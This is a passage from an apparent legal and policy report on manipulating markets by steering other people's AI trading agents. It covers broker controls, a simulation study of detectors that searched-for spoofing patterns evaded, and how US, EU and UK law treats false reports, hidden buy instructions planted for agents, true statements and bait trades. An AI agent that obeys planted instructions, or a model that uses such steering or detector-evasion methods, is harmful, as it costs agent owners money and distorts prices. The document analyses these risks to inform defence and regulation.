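Brokers could make steering less profitable without detecting it. The News International lists controls that are becoming standard: caps on order size, no withdrawals, no trading with borrowed money, and approval before an agent sells long-term holdings. The withdrawal block and the approval step don't affect purchases, but the ban on borrowing helps. It would have halved the money available to the agent in Wang and Saxena's test of false news.

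A cap on the size of each order slows one agent but does little to stop many agents from buying at once. A broker could instead limit how much of a stock all its customers' agents may buy in a day. If the limit were 5% of normal daily trading in the mining shares, or $2,500, only eight agents could spend their $300 each. In the order book described earlier, the price would reach only 21 cents. But the broker would also have to refuse the ninth customer when the good news was real, and agents at other brokers could keep buying.

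Approval steps help even when owners approve everything. People answer their phones at different times, so the orders would arrive over hours instead of minutes, giving other traders time to sell to the agents. The same delay is a drawback for owners who want to trade quickly. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) points out that people will struggle to review AI recommendations before the best moment to trade has passed.

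Restricting agents to heavily traded assets would deal with the problem most directly, since an outsider gains almost nothing by moving a deep market slightly. Rakuten Securities did something similar with Chinese stocks during Japan's wave of account hijackings. The restriction would hurt honest customers who want the excluded shares and small companies that need investors. It would also rule out asking an agent for "little-known tickers", which Robinhood itself suggests. A broker could soften the restriction by letting customers buy the excluded stocks themselves. For tokens, a fixed list isn't enough, because a liquidity pool that was deep last week may be nearly empty today.

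### What TradeGauntlet measured

Nandi and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of trading controls in a simulated order book. They gave two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, legitimate tasks in 1,680 sessions. The models had to buy a set quantity in some sessions and continuously offer to buy and sell in others. Automatic controls rejected certain orders, while separate detectors looked for suspicious patterns.

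The only alerts came from models accidentally trading with themselves. Without controls, this happened in 12 of Sonnet's 60 sessions as a market maker and in three of Haiku's 240. The controls reduced the number to zero by rejecting every such order, so the models' judgement had not necessarily improved. They also cut Sonnet's completed trading by about 15%, mostly by limiting how many prices it could quote at once. A one-sentence reminder about proper conduct reduced Sonnet's alerts. It made Haiku trade less but did not detectably reduce its alerts.

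The researchers then had a search program look for spoofing-like patterns that would avoid their fixed rules. They tested the patterns it found against those rules and two other detectors:

| Detector | Evasive sessions caught | False alarms on an honest large market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 |
| Ratio of order activity to trades | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 |
| Detector trained on examples | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 |

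The trained detector's perfect score is less impressive because its training examples came from the same family of patterns as the test cases. The fixed rules can also detect more than the table suggests. When Nandi and colleagues replayed some of the patterns on real share prices with no controls in place, the rules flagged 16 to 23 of 30 sessions.

Limiting the total size of an account's waiting orders reduced the best gains the searches found by roughly 40%. Halving that limit brought the reduction to about 60% to 67%, but it shut out the large market makers almost entirely.

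These detectors probably wouldn't catch the mining speculator, because they look for deceptive orders within one account, and neither she nor the agents place any. In the study's closest parallel to steering, a check rejected one large order but accepted the same quantity split into six smaller ones. Steered agents split the buying among hundreds of accounts, and possibly several brokers, without anyone having to arrange it.

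## Whether United States law reaches someone who steers another person's agent

In the United States, the speculator who published a false report about the mining company committed securities fraud, and the fact that only software read the report probably would not help her. The law is less clear if she planted an instruction, told the truth, or used real purchases as bait. If she traded a joke token instead of a share, the securities laws may not apply. Prosecutors or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, would then have to use other laws.

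### What the SEC has to prove

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans any "manipulative or deceptive device" in connection with buying or selling a security. The SEC applies it through Rule 10b-5, which covers schemes to defraud, untrue or misleading statements of material fact, and any other practice that operates as a fraud. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would likely think it important. A large contract is clearly material for a company whose shares cost 20 cents.

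The connection between the fraud and a trade can be loose. In *SEC v. Zandford* (2002), the Supreme Court found it enough that a broker's fraud coincided with sales of his client's securities. A report written to make people buy a particular share easily meets this test.

The SEC must also prove scienter, the intent to deceive or manipulate, although most courts accept recklessness. A satirist who invents an executive's arrest has no such intent, even if hundreds of agents treat the story as true and sell. The speculator does, because she knew there was no contract. Since she sold shares, the SEC could also sue her under section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, parts of which require only negligence.

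An owner who sues for her own losses must show that she relied on the lie, which is difficult if her agent read the report but she didn't. Courts often presume reliance when a share trades in an efficient market, on the theory that the lie affected the price everyone paid, but a thin market seldom counts as efficient.

The SEC does not have to prove reliance, because it sues as a regulator and not as a cheated investor. It could therefore win by proving that the speculator knowingly published a material lie in connection with her trading, even without knowing what each agent read. She would be liable even if no agent had bought, though she would then have little profit to hand back.

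Section 9 of the 1934 act deals with manipulation more directly. Section 9(a)(2), as reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 78i. Manipulation of security prices*, bans a series of trades that raises or lowers a price, or creates active trading, for the purpose of getting others to buy or sell. It doesn't mention deception. An older version on govinfo covered only securities registered on an exchange, but the current one also covers unlisted shares, which include many 20-cent stocks. Section 9(a)(2) fits the mining speculator poorly because she bought her shares to own them at a low price and attracted buyers with a report, not with her trades. Section 9(a)(4) fits her better because it bans a seller from attracting buyers with a statement she knows, or has good reason to believe, is false.

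### Lying to a machine

If the speculator wrote her report only for agents, and only agents read it, her lawyers could argue that she deceived nobody. The closest precedent is *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

In October 2007, Oleksandr Dorozhko, who lived in Ukraine, opened an account at Interactive Brokers with $42,500. On 17 October, a hacker broke into a server and downloaded the unpublished results of IMS Health, a healthcare data company. Thirty-seven minutes later, Dorozhko began spending almost all his money on options that would pay off if IMS shares soon fell sharply. The company announced poor results that afternoon, the shares dropped 28% the next morning, and he made $286,457. The SEC accused him of being the hacker.

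The trial judge refused to freeze the money. She read earlier Supreme Court cases as limiting deception to people who break a duty of trust, and Dorozhko owed no such duty to anyone involved. The appeals court disagreed, holding that although silence is fraud only when someone has a duty to speak, nobody may lie in commercial dealings. It said it was "plainly deceptive" for a hacker to impersonate someone to get secret information. The judges were less sure that exploiting a weakness in code was deceptive, since it might be mere theft. They sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which had happened, and the SEC won in 2010 without a trial.

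The Second Circuit has treated logging in with a stolen name as deception, even if no person is misled. In *United States v. Khalupsky* (2021), it applied the same reasoning when it upheld the convictions of traders who had bought unpublished press releases from hackers.

The defence has a serious argument, however, that the false report deceived no victim. The Second Circuit also noted in *Dorozhko* that fraud under section 10(b) always involves "some act that gives the victim a false impression". A language model is not a victim, and it is debatable whether it has impressions. The owner is a victim but never saw the report, so had no impression of it. The hacker at least claimed to be a real user whom the server's operator had chosen to trust, whereas a false news story involves no such impersonation, and the owner chose to let software act on whatever it found. In a criminal case, judges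 are also supposed to resolve real doubts about a law's meaning in the defendant's favour.

The SEC could answer that the owner did have a false impression, because she believed her agent was buying on real news. The agent's explanation, if she read it, repeated the lie. Other investors saw the price rise and had no way to know that a false report had caused it. Rule 10b-5 also bans making an untrue statement, and the speculator did that when she published the report. The SEC's side seems stronger, because if a lie were legal whenever software read it first, people could legally deceive most of the professional traders who use programs to scan the news.

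Other courts have ruled on schemes that targeted programs. In Coscia's spoofing case, the judges upheld the conviction although trading software did much of the reacting to his orders. The judges who acquitted Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers of wire fraud found that the defendants had misrepresented nothing, not that a program's owner cannot be defrauded.

Materiality could be harder for the SEC to prove. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and some text that leads a model to trade would not influence a sensible person. If the speculator's report announced that the mining company had signed a contract with the planet Mars, a judge might find that no reasonable investor would care, even if agents bought the shares. No court has decided the question, and the SEC would have to argue that an investor who reasonably delegates her reading would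 want to know that her agent was about to act on nonsense.

The federal appeal courts also disagree about what counts as deception. In 2007 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, decided that a scheme is deceptive only if it breaches some duty of candid disclosure. That case concerned banks that had done business with Enron, not people who had published lies themselves. The speculator's false report would therefore probably be illegal in Texas too, but the SEC would find it harder to sue there over a planted instruction that contained no false statement.

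### Acting through someone else's account

The speculator never placed the agents' orders. This matters more if the SEC wants to treat the orders she induced as manipulative trades, and little if it relies on her false report, which she published herself.

Section 20(b) of the 1934 act makes it illegal to do "through or by means of any other person" what would be illegal to do oneself. The act defines a person as a human being, a company or a government body. That covers an AI agent's owner but not the agent itself, which trades in the owner's account with the owner's money. The SEC could argue that the speculator acted by means of the 200 owners, none of whom did anything wrong. If a court found that the owners had done nothing at all, the agents would look more like tools, and the SEC could turn to Rule 10b-5, which applies to anyone who uses a fraudulent device "directly or indirectly".

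Control is a bigger obstacle than personhood. In *SEC v. Coffey* (1974), the Sixth Circuit read section 20(b) as applying only to someone who knowingly uses a person under her control. An executive who orders an assistant to place trades controls the assistant. Someone who posts a story and hopes that agents will react influences them without controlling them. Someone who plants a hidden instruction that agents follow nearly every time comes closer to control, though she still cannot choose when they read it or how much they buy.

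Criminal law has a broader provision, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), under which anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if she or another person did it directly is guilty as though she had done it. Prosecutors have long used it against people who trick an innocent bank clerk or employee into committing the act. The statute does not require the intermediary to be a person, so it should also apply to someone who acts through software.

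Both provisions apply only if the act would have been illegal had the speculator done it herself. Buying $60,000 of mining shares is ordinarily legal. If she had placed all 200 orders from her own accounts to push up the price and attract other buyers, she would have broken section 9(a)(2), and causing strangers' agents to place them for the same purpose should break it too. But if she wanted only to sell her shares to the agents, she didn't intend their orders to attract other buyers, and the SEC would do better to sue her over the lie.

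### Four ways to steer an agent

The following table assumes that the asset is a share and that the SEC can prove what the outsider did and why.

| Conduct | Best argument that it is illegal | Best defence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false report aimed at agents | It is a knowing lie about a material fact, and the SEC need not prove reliance | Software has no beliefs, and no person read the report | Illegal |
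| A hidden instruction to buy | It claims false authority or conceals its purpose from people | A command is neither true nor false, and only exploits a flaw in the model | Probably illegal if it claims false authority, otherwise uncertain |
| A true statement chosen because agents overreact | It leaves out facts, which makes it misleading | It is true, and the speaker has no duty to say more | Legal if nothing important is missing |
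| Real trades used as bait | Section 9(a)(2) bans trades that move a price to make others trade | The trades were real and risked the trader's own money | Probably illegal, but courts disagree about whether deception is necessary |

#### Hidden instructions

Whether a hidden instruction counts as deception may depend on its wording. In the CrAIBench trading case, the planted text falsely attributed its instruction to the owner's security policy, much as a hacker might use a false identity. A bare command to buy a token contains no such lie. It works because the model cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's text. This resembles exploiting a weakness in code, which the Second Circuit was unsure counted as deception.

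The SEC would probably argue that hiding the text is itself deceptive. A page that looks to people like an ordinary product review but contains instructions for software has a false appearance, and the ban on schemes to defraud does not require a false statement. The defence would argue that hiding the text is a form of silence by someone who had no duty to warn anybody.

A hidden instruction makes intent easier to prove. Someone who writes a false news story can say she believed a bad source, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for putting an instruction to buy a particular share in text that people cannot see, especially if whoever wrote it had just bought the share.

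#### True statements

Suppose the SEC is investigating a company over something minor, and an outsider has bet that its shares will fall. She repeats the news accurately on sites that AI agents read because she expects the agents to overreact, as the models in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash did to a similar headline.

If the SEC closed the investigation last year and she leaves that out, her post is a half-truth, and Rule 10b-5 covers it. If the post is complete, she has probably done nothing illegal. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that silence violates the rule's ban on false statements only if it makes something else the speaker said misleading. She also has no duty to tell the agents' owners about her bet, but she could not claim to have no stake in the price.

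The best argument for banning true posts that make other people's agents overreact is that the outsider knows the price will be wrong and profits from making it so. But a ban would also threaten journalists and investors who expose real frauds, since they too may expect the price to fall sharply. It would also make the legality of publishing a fact depend on how badly other people's software handled it.

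#### Real trades

An outsider who knows that agents buy from a list of the day's biggest gainers could instead buy a thinly traded share until it appears on that list. Although she buys openly and says nothing false, she makes a series of trades that raises the price, for the purpose of getting others to buy, which is almost exactly what section 9(a)(2) describes.

Some courts have accepted that purpose alone can make real trades illegal. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit upheld penalties against two brokers who had propped up a share's price with real bids and purchases. The court observed that Congress seemed to have decided that manipulation could be illegal solely because of the trader's purpose. In *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021), the Second Circuit held that ordinary open-market trades can be manipulative if the trader intends them to be.

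Other decisions are more favourable to the defence. In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held that lawful short sales were not manipulation, even if the seller wanted the price to drop, because the seller had not deceived the market. In *United States v. Mulheren* (1991), the Second Circuit overturned the conviction of a trader who had bought 75,000 shares just before the price reached a level that suited another investor. The court doubted that buying shares solely to raise their price was a crime. Even assuming it was, the court found too little evidence that this had been his only purpose.

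Scholars have had a similar dispute. Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in 1991 that the law should stop treating real trades as manipulation. They reasoned that a trader who pushes a price up by buying tends to push it down again by selling, so she should usually lose money, and that outsiders cannot reliably tell her purchases from honest ones. Thel's *Regulation of Manipulation Under Section 10(b)* ties the meaning of manipulation to the public's interest in security prices. On that view, a trade can do harm by distorting a price even if the counterparty knows exactly what she is selling.

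Fischel and Ross's point about profits no longer holds once a crowd predictably buys after the trader does. The more reliably agents chase rising prices, the weaker the economic case for leaving this kind of trading alone.

Proof would still be difficult, because investors often buy a share partly in the expectation that others will follow. The SEC would look for purchases that make sense only as a way to attract the agents, such as when a trader buys in a quick burst just before the list updates, pays more than necessary, and sells as soon as the agents start buying. Messages about how the agents choose shares would be stronger evidence.

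### Whether an agent token is a security

All of these securities laws apply only if a security is involved. SEC staff concluded in the February 2025 *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* that typical meme coins are not securities, because buyers do not pool money in a business and any profit comes from speculation, not from the promoters' work. They compared the coins to collectibles and wrote that the federal securities laws therefore do not protect people who buy or hold them. They left fraud involving such coins to other federal and state agencies.

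The staff statement had no legal force and did not cover securities disguised as meme coins. In March 2026, however, the commission itself adopted a similar view in the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), which groups meme coins with digital collectibles. The agencies note that courts still make the final decision, using a test from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946). Under *Howey*, people buy a security when they invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others.

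Under the 2026 interpretation, a token that is not itself a security can still be sold as part of an investment contract, which is a security. This happens when the issuer attracts buyers by promising to do important work that should make them money. A detailed plan with milestones, staff and funding is likely to count as such a promise, while vague enthusiasm is not. Promises by unconnected fans count only if the issuer authorised them.

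GOAT, MOLT and LOBSTAR therefore look like collectibles, at least if nobody selling them promised to build something. GOAT's creator is unknown, and Truth Terminal's posts about an imaginary species did not amount to a business plan. A token sold to pay for developing an agent or trading platform is more likely to involve a security. Company shares remain securities when they trade as tokens on a blockchain, so putting the mining shares on one would not help the speculator.

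The agencies did not address what happens when an AI agent runs a project's official account. They treat official social media accounts as a place where buyers can reasonably take an issuer's promises seriously. If a stranger prompted the agent to post a detailed development plan, buyers could say that the issuer had made a promise, and the issuer could reply that it never authorised one.

### The CFTC's powers

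Lawyers initially disagreed about who would police tokens that the SEC no longer claimed authority over. Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025), in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities*, called it an open question. The National Law Review noted that the CFTC can act against fraud and manipulation in ordinary "spot" sales of commodities, but had not yet claimed authority over meme coins. In the 2026 interpretation, the agencies wrote that almost any token that is not a security "could" be a commodity, with certain digital dollars as the main exception. That makes a CFTC case more likely, but a court might not accept one over a particular meme coin.

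Rule 180.1, which the CFTC modelled on Rule 10b-5, bans lies and manipulative schemes in connection with futures, swaps and interstate commodity sales. Recklessness is enough to violate it. A false report or hidden instruction aimed at agents would therefore raise the same arguments about deceiving machines. The CFTC has no exact equivalent of section 9(a)(2) for real trades used as bait. It could call the trades a manipulative scheme under Rule 180.1, or use a separate ban on price manipulation that requires proof that the trader intended to create an artificial price and succeeded.

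In March 2021 the CFTC used these powers against an alleged token pump-and-dump, suing John McAfee, the antivirus entrepreneur, and his adviser Jimmy Watson. It accused them of buying little-known tokens, recommending them to McAfee's large Twitter following without revealing their holdings, and selling as the price rose, for a profit of about $2 million. McAfee died in custody in Spain that June, and Watson settled in 2022. The CFTC could have made much the same complaint if the followers had been AI agents.

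The CFTC lacks general authority to supervise the exchanges where people buy tokens outright. It can sue after a fraud but cannot require those exchanges to watch for suspicious trades, as stock exchanges must. The Clarity Act would split oversight of crypto between the two agencies and give the CFTC the larger share. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2025, but the bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026. According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), it now faces major obstacles.

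The agencies have continued without Congress. In March they signed a memorandum on working together, according to the law firm Willkie. In August the SEC proposed two exemptions from registration for crypto issuers and a safe harbour from treatment as a security. *Atkins* (Randall, 2026) describes the proposals as a historic shift. Issuers exempt from registration normally remain subject to the rules against fraud, but the SEC's antifraud rules do not cover a token that is not a security. In October, *CFTC, SEC Crypto Rules Advance as Spot Market Gap Persists* (Smith, 2026) reported that spot exchanges still lacked a complete set of federal rules. In November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen asked the SEC to withdraw two crypto measures that they believe would create loopholes (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*).

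### Wire fraud and computer misuse

Prosecutors can avoid the argument about securities and commodities by charging wire fraud, which covers schemes to get money or property through material lies sent electronically. They don't have to prove that anyone relied on the lie or that the scheme succeeded. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can be guilty even if she did not intend to leave the victim worse off overall. So the speculator could not defend herself by saying the agents received real shares at the market price.

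The Justice Department now prefers charges such as wire fraud in cryptocurrency cases. In April 2025, Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to avoid charges that would require them to prove that a token was a security or commodity if another charge would do. He also disbanded the department's specialist cryptocurrency team. But wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, so it is a poor fit for cases where someone steers an agent with true statements, bare commands or real trades.

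In October 2024, federal prosecutors in Boston charged 18 people and companies over token manipulation, including four firms that sold "market making" to token issuers. Some of these firms used bots to trade tokens back and forth between their own accounts, making the tokens look popular. To catch them, the FBI created its own company and token, NexFundAI, and let the firms offer their services. One of the firms, CLS Global, pleaded guilty and paid about $428,000. Another, Gotbit, gave up about $23 million, and its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, received an eight-month sentence in 2025.

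Nobody in these cases is known to have targeted AI agents. But fake trades would mislead an AI agent that picks tokens by trading volume, just as they would a human buyer, and such trades are deceptive even without planted text. The investigation worked because the firms advertised their services and negotiated with undercover investigators, but a lone speculator could steer AI agents without hiring anyone.

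The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, might cover hidden instructions that contain no lie. Arnold & Porter (2009) noted after *Dorozhko* that prosecutors more often charge hacking under this act than as securities fraud. Much of the act concerns people who enter a computer without permission, and someone who posts text on a public website has not entered the agent's computer, because the agent fetched the text from the website.

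Another part of the act bans intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending information or commands, even if the sender does not break in. Damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a system. Prosecutors could argue that a planted instruction impairs an agent by making it act for a stranger. The defence would reply that the software worked exactly as before, and that an unwise purchase is not damage to a computer. The prosecutors' argument is stronger if the instruction leaves a false entry in the agent's memory, because that changes stored data.

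### Gaps in the law, evidence and enforcement

The law has no obvious gap for a false report about a share, but it is difficult to find the writer and prove that she knew the report was false. Unlike Marimuthu and Nagaicevs, she leaves no unauthorised trades to show investigators that a crime has taken place.

A hidden instruction alone may expose a narrow gap in the law. Congress or the SEC could close it by treating text that secretly directs someone else's trading software as a deceptive device, without deciding whether software can hold a false belief. The lack of liability for a complete and true statement, however, is mostly deliberate, because lawmakers and courts have chosen to protect people who publish accurate information, even if they profit from it.

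A lie about a meme coin does not violate section 10(b), because the token is not a security, but it can still be wire fraud or a violation of Rule 180.1. State officials can also sue. New York's attorney general, for instance, can bring a case over fraud in securities or commodities without proving intent. But no agency's staff routinely examine token trading, so investigators may never learn of conduct they could prosecute.

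Even a clear law has little effect if regulators lack the capacity to enforce it. In a letter to the SEC's chairman, Senator Warren (2026) pointed out that the agency brought 456 enforcement actions in the year to September 2025, down from 583 the year before and an average of 765 over the previous decade. The total was the lowest in more than 20 years. The SEC filed 200 of the 456 in the first three months, under the previous chairman, and averaged about 28 a month for the rest of the year. Warren also cited heavy staff losses and the resignation of the enforcement director after six months.

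She is a critic of the current leadership, and the number of cases is a crude measure. The SEC has answered that it deliberately moved resources from routine violations to fraud, and manipulation by false report is one of the frauds it says it cares about. But a lawsuit over a hidden instruction would test the limits of the law, and Lundy (2026), in *SEC's "Back To Basics" Enforcement Agenda Under Chairman Atkins*, finds that the agency now favours traditional, provable fraud over such cases.

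The CFTC is much smaller than the SEC, and its chairman, Michael Selig, cast its only vote on the 2026 interpretation. Neither agency is likely to spend months on a speculator who made $5,000 from one mining stock. Either would have more reason to do so if it could link her to dozens of similar trades, but the 200 owners each lost at most $300 and may never have realised that anyone steered their agents.

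## The same conduct under European Union and British law

For shares, European Union and British law against manipulation is broader than American law. A regulator can punish someone who steers other people's AI agents without proving that she traded or that anyone believed her, and sometimes without proving that she meant to mislead. But the EU's market-abuse rules mostly do not protect people who buy tokens that trade only on decentralised exchanges.

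### What Article 12 covers

The main law is the Market Abuse Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014). Article 15 bans manipulation and attempts at it. Article 12 defines manipulation, and three parts of the definition could apply to steering:

- Article 12(1)(a) covers trades, orders and "any other behaviour" likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or to secure an artificial price.
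- Article 12(1)(b) covers trades, orders and "any other activity or behaviour" likely to affect a price that use a fictitious device or another form of "deception or contrivance".
- Article 12(1)(c) covers spreading information likely to have either of the effects in (a), if the person knew or ought to have known that it was false or misleading.

A person can therefore break all three without placing an order. Planting text that makes other people's agents buy counts as behaviour, and in a thin market it is likely to affect the price. The regulator doesn't have to treat the agents' orders as the speculator's own, so the American argument about whether she controlled the agents or their owners hardly arises.

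The regulation covers shares and other instruments that trade on an EU exchange or similar venue, wherever in the world the manipulator acts. It would not normally cover a share that trades only in the United States. But many small North American mining companies also have shares on the Frankfurt exchange's open market. A speculator in Nevada who manipulated one of these shares could break EU law without realising it, though collecting a fine from her would be difficult.

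### When intent matters

Neither (a) nor (b) mentions intent, and carelessness is enough to breach (c). Someone accused under (a) can defend herself by showing that she had legitimate reasons and followed a practice that a national regulator has formally accepted.

France's market regulator fined Bloomberg €5 million in December 2019. Three years earlier, Bloomberg's journalists had relayed a fake press release about the construction company Vinci, whose shares briefly fell 18%. The regulator decided that the journalists should have checked the release, even though Bloomberg had not written it. An appeal court later cut the fine to €3 million.

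Article 21 requires regulators to take press freedom into account when they apply (c), unless the publisher profits from the information or intends to mislead the market. That should protect a satirist whose made-up story about an arrest fools some agents, even though he knew it was false, but it would not protect the mining speculator.

Criminal law is narrower. A 2014 directive requires almost every EU country to make manipulation a crime when it is serious and intentional, and lets countries go further. A regulator might therefore fine someone whom a criminal court would acquit.

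### The four cases under Article 12

No European court has ruled on steering an AI agent. The likely results below are for a share that the regulation covers.

| Conduct | Likely result | Difference from American law |
|---|---|---|
| A false report aimed at agents | Manipulation | Carelessness can be enough |
| A hidden instruction to buy | Probably manipulation | A bare command is easier to punish |
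| A true statement chosen because agents overreact | Legal if it is a complete statement of fact, but an opinion may require disclosure | The speaker may have to reveal her bet |
| Real trades used as bait | Probably manipulation | The regulator need not prove deception |

A false report fits (c) even if only software reads it, because the regulation does not require anyone to have believed the information. Point (c) also avoids the American difficulty over reports too absurd to matter to a reasonable investor, because false information counts if it secures an artificial price. The regulator could therefore point to the effect of the agents' buying on the share price. The EU's Court of Justice held in *IMC Securities* (2011) that an artificial price need not last for any minimum time.

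A hidden instruction fits (b) best. A bare command contains no lie, but (b) covers "contrivance" as well as deception, and that word seems to describe text hidden from people and written to take over their software. The defence could answer that a contrivance must still mislead somebody, and that a model following a command has not been misled. Even if a court agreed, the regulator could rely on (a), since the agents' orders would signal that their owners wanted the share when they did not.

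For true statements, the main difference is in Article 12(2)(d). It treats people as manipulators if they take a position, voice an opinion about the share in the media, and profit from the effect on its price without properly disclosing their interest. An outsider who has bet on a fall and posts that a company's shares look overpriced must reveal the bet. If she only repeats a fact accurately, it is not clear that she has voiced an opinion. A regulator could call her post "other behaviour" that secures an artificial price, but a court would probably reject that reading because it would make the requirement of false information in Article 12(1)(c) almost pointless.

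Disclosure may do little for the agents' owners. A model could read that the author has bet against the share and sell anyway.

Real trades used as bait fall under (a), which does not require deception if the price is artificial. The regulation also lists orders placed to start or strengthen a trend as an example of a misleading signal, and buying a share only to get it onto a list that agents follow is almost exactly that. Larsen and Veiby's acquittal suggests that criminal judges may hesitate to punish such trading, but Walter's fine shows that a regulator might still penalise it.

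### Agent tokens under MiCA

MiCA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023), contains separate market-abuse rules for crypto-assets in Articles 86 to 92. They cover insider dealing and manipulation, and require crypto firms to look for both. The FMA, Austria's financial regulator, says the rules are modelled on the Market Abuse Regulation.

MiCA's definition of manipulation closely follows Article 12 but is more lenient towards real trades. Under the text reproduced in micawtf's *Article 91*, a legitimate reason is enough to excuse a trade that sends a misleading signal, even if the trade does not follow an officially accepted practice. Someone who buys a token purely to attract agents would still struggle to name a legitimate reason.

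The larger difference is in which assets the rules protect. *Article 86 Scope of the rules on market abuse*, from ESMA, which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, shows that the rules apply only to crypto-assets admitted to trading or for which someone has requested admission. In practice, admission requires a trading platform with an operator who decides what to list. Nobody admits a token to an automated market maker, because anyone can open a pool.

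An agent token that trades only in such a pool is therefore generally outside MiCA's ban on manipulation, even if an outsider plants blatant lies about it. The ban thus doesn't cover most new agent tokens in their first hours or days, when their markets tend to be thinnest. BOB, the token that a promoter told agents on Moltbook to buy, seems never to have traded outside such a pool.

The ban applies to trading everywhere once a platform in the EU lists the token or receives a request to list it. *Fintech Insights 12 MiCA prevention of market abuse*, by the Maltese law firm Mamo TCV, notes that this includes trades on a decentralised exchange. A hidden instruction to buy a token from a pool could therefore be outside the rules until an EU platform receives an application to list the token, and illegal from then on.

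MiCA may also apply in other ways. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2023) says that the rules should cover a crypto-asset if derivatives based on it trade on a regulated European venue, although few small agent tokens have such derivatives. *Crypto-asset market abuse under EU MiCA* suggests that the rules may indirectly reach some trading in assets that no platform has admitted, which could happen if the trading also moved the price of an admitted asset. But manipulating a token in a $100,000 pool will not noticeably move the price of ether.

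National criminal law may fill part of the gap. A 2019 EU directive requires most member states to punish anyone who intentionally causes a transfer of money or virtual currency by interfering with an information system or introducing data into one "without right". The transfer must cause an unlawful loss and be meant to produce an unlawful gain. Planting an instruction that makes an agent swap its dollars for a worthless token resembles this offence. As with the American hacking law, it is uncertain whether posting text on a public page is enough.

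ESMA issued guidelines in April 2025 on how national regulators should supervise crypto markets for abuse. The guidelines take account of the heavy use of social media to promote tokens and the ease of trading across borders, both of which matter for steering. There is no public record of a European regulator bringing a case under either regulation against anyone for steering an AI agent.

### British law on shares

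Britain kept the Market Abuse Regulation when it left the EU, so the four cases would probably turn out much the same way under British law. The FCA can impose an unlimited fine without going to a criminal court. The British rules also list signs of deception under Article 12(1)(b). One of these signs, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Annex II, Section 2*, is false information spread online that is likely to move a price in favour of the person behind it. The FCA could therefore pursue the speculator's report under (b) as well as (c).

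Britain did not adopt the EU's directive on criminal penalties. Instead, prosecutors can use two offences in the Financial Services Act 2012, each with a maximum sentence of ten years.

Section 89 covers people who make a statement they know to be materially false or misleading, or are reckless about whether it is, and people who dishonestly conceal material facts. They must intend to induce someone to trade, or be reckless about whether their conduct might do so. The person induced does not have to be the one who received the statement. This helps prosecutors when an agent reads the report and the agent's owner ends up with the shares, although the defence could still argue that an owner who knew nothing about the report was not induced to trade.

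Section 90 covers conduct that intentionally creates a false or misleading impression of the market in an investment, or of its price or value. It could apply to bait trades. It could also apply to a hidden instruction if the speculator wanted other investors to mistake the agents' buying for real interest. If she wanted only to sell her own shares to the agents, prosecutors would find it harder to prove that she meant to create an impression in anyone's mind.

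### Lying to a machine in Britain

The Fraud Act 2006, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, addresses the question that American courts have not settled. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation to gain money or property, or to cause someone else a loss. Section 2(5) allows a court to treat a representation as made when someone submits it to a system "designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", whether or not a human is involved.

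Parliament was thinking of devices such as card readers, but the words also fit an AI agent. The defence might argue that the speculator submitted her report to a website, not to an agent. This argument looks weak because a website is itself a system for conveying communications. Prosecutors also do not have to show that anyone believed the report or lost money.

The Fraud Act may not cover every hidden instruction, because a representation has to state or imply something about facts, law or a person's state of mind. Text that claims to come from the agent's owner does this. A bare command does so only if the court accepts that giving an agent an order implies a right to give it. A true statement that omits nothing important is not fraud, and real trades are fraud only if they imply something false.

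The Fraud Act covers property of any kind, so for now it is the most useful British law against someone who lies to AI agents about a token.

### Britain's unfinished crypto rules

Britain has written market-abuse rules for crypto, but they are not yet in force. The FCA published the final rules on 30 June 2026 in *PS26/9*, along with rules on what trading platforms must disclose about the tokens they list. AIMA's *FCA publishes final rules for the new UK cryptoasset regime* (2026) gives the starting date as 25 October 2027. Firms can apply for authorisation until the end of February 2027.

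The British rules will ban insider dealing and manipulation, but like MiCA they will cover a token only if it has been admitted to a trading platform or someone has applied for its admission. Manipulation of a token that trades only in a decentralised pool would again be left to the general law of fraud. According to The Block's *UK sets capital, market abuse rules in landmark crypto framework*, the FCA narrowed the duty of large platforms to monitor activity on blockchains. That may make it harder for a platform to connect a burst of purchases by agents in a pool with someone selling the same token on the platform itself.

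### What British regulators have said about AI agents

The FCA's *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026*, published in June 2026, comes close to describing steering. It warns that deceptive designs may start to target the AI agents that choose products for consumers. It adds that a manipulated agent could carry out thousands of transactions in seconds, and that flaws in widely used agents could push markets in one direction. These are the main elements of a pump-and-dump through other people's agents, but the scan discusses them as risks to consumers and market stability, and does not describe an outsider who profits from the price change.

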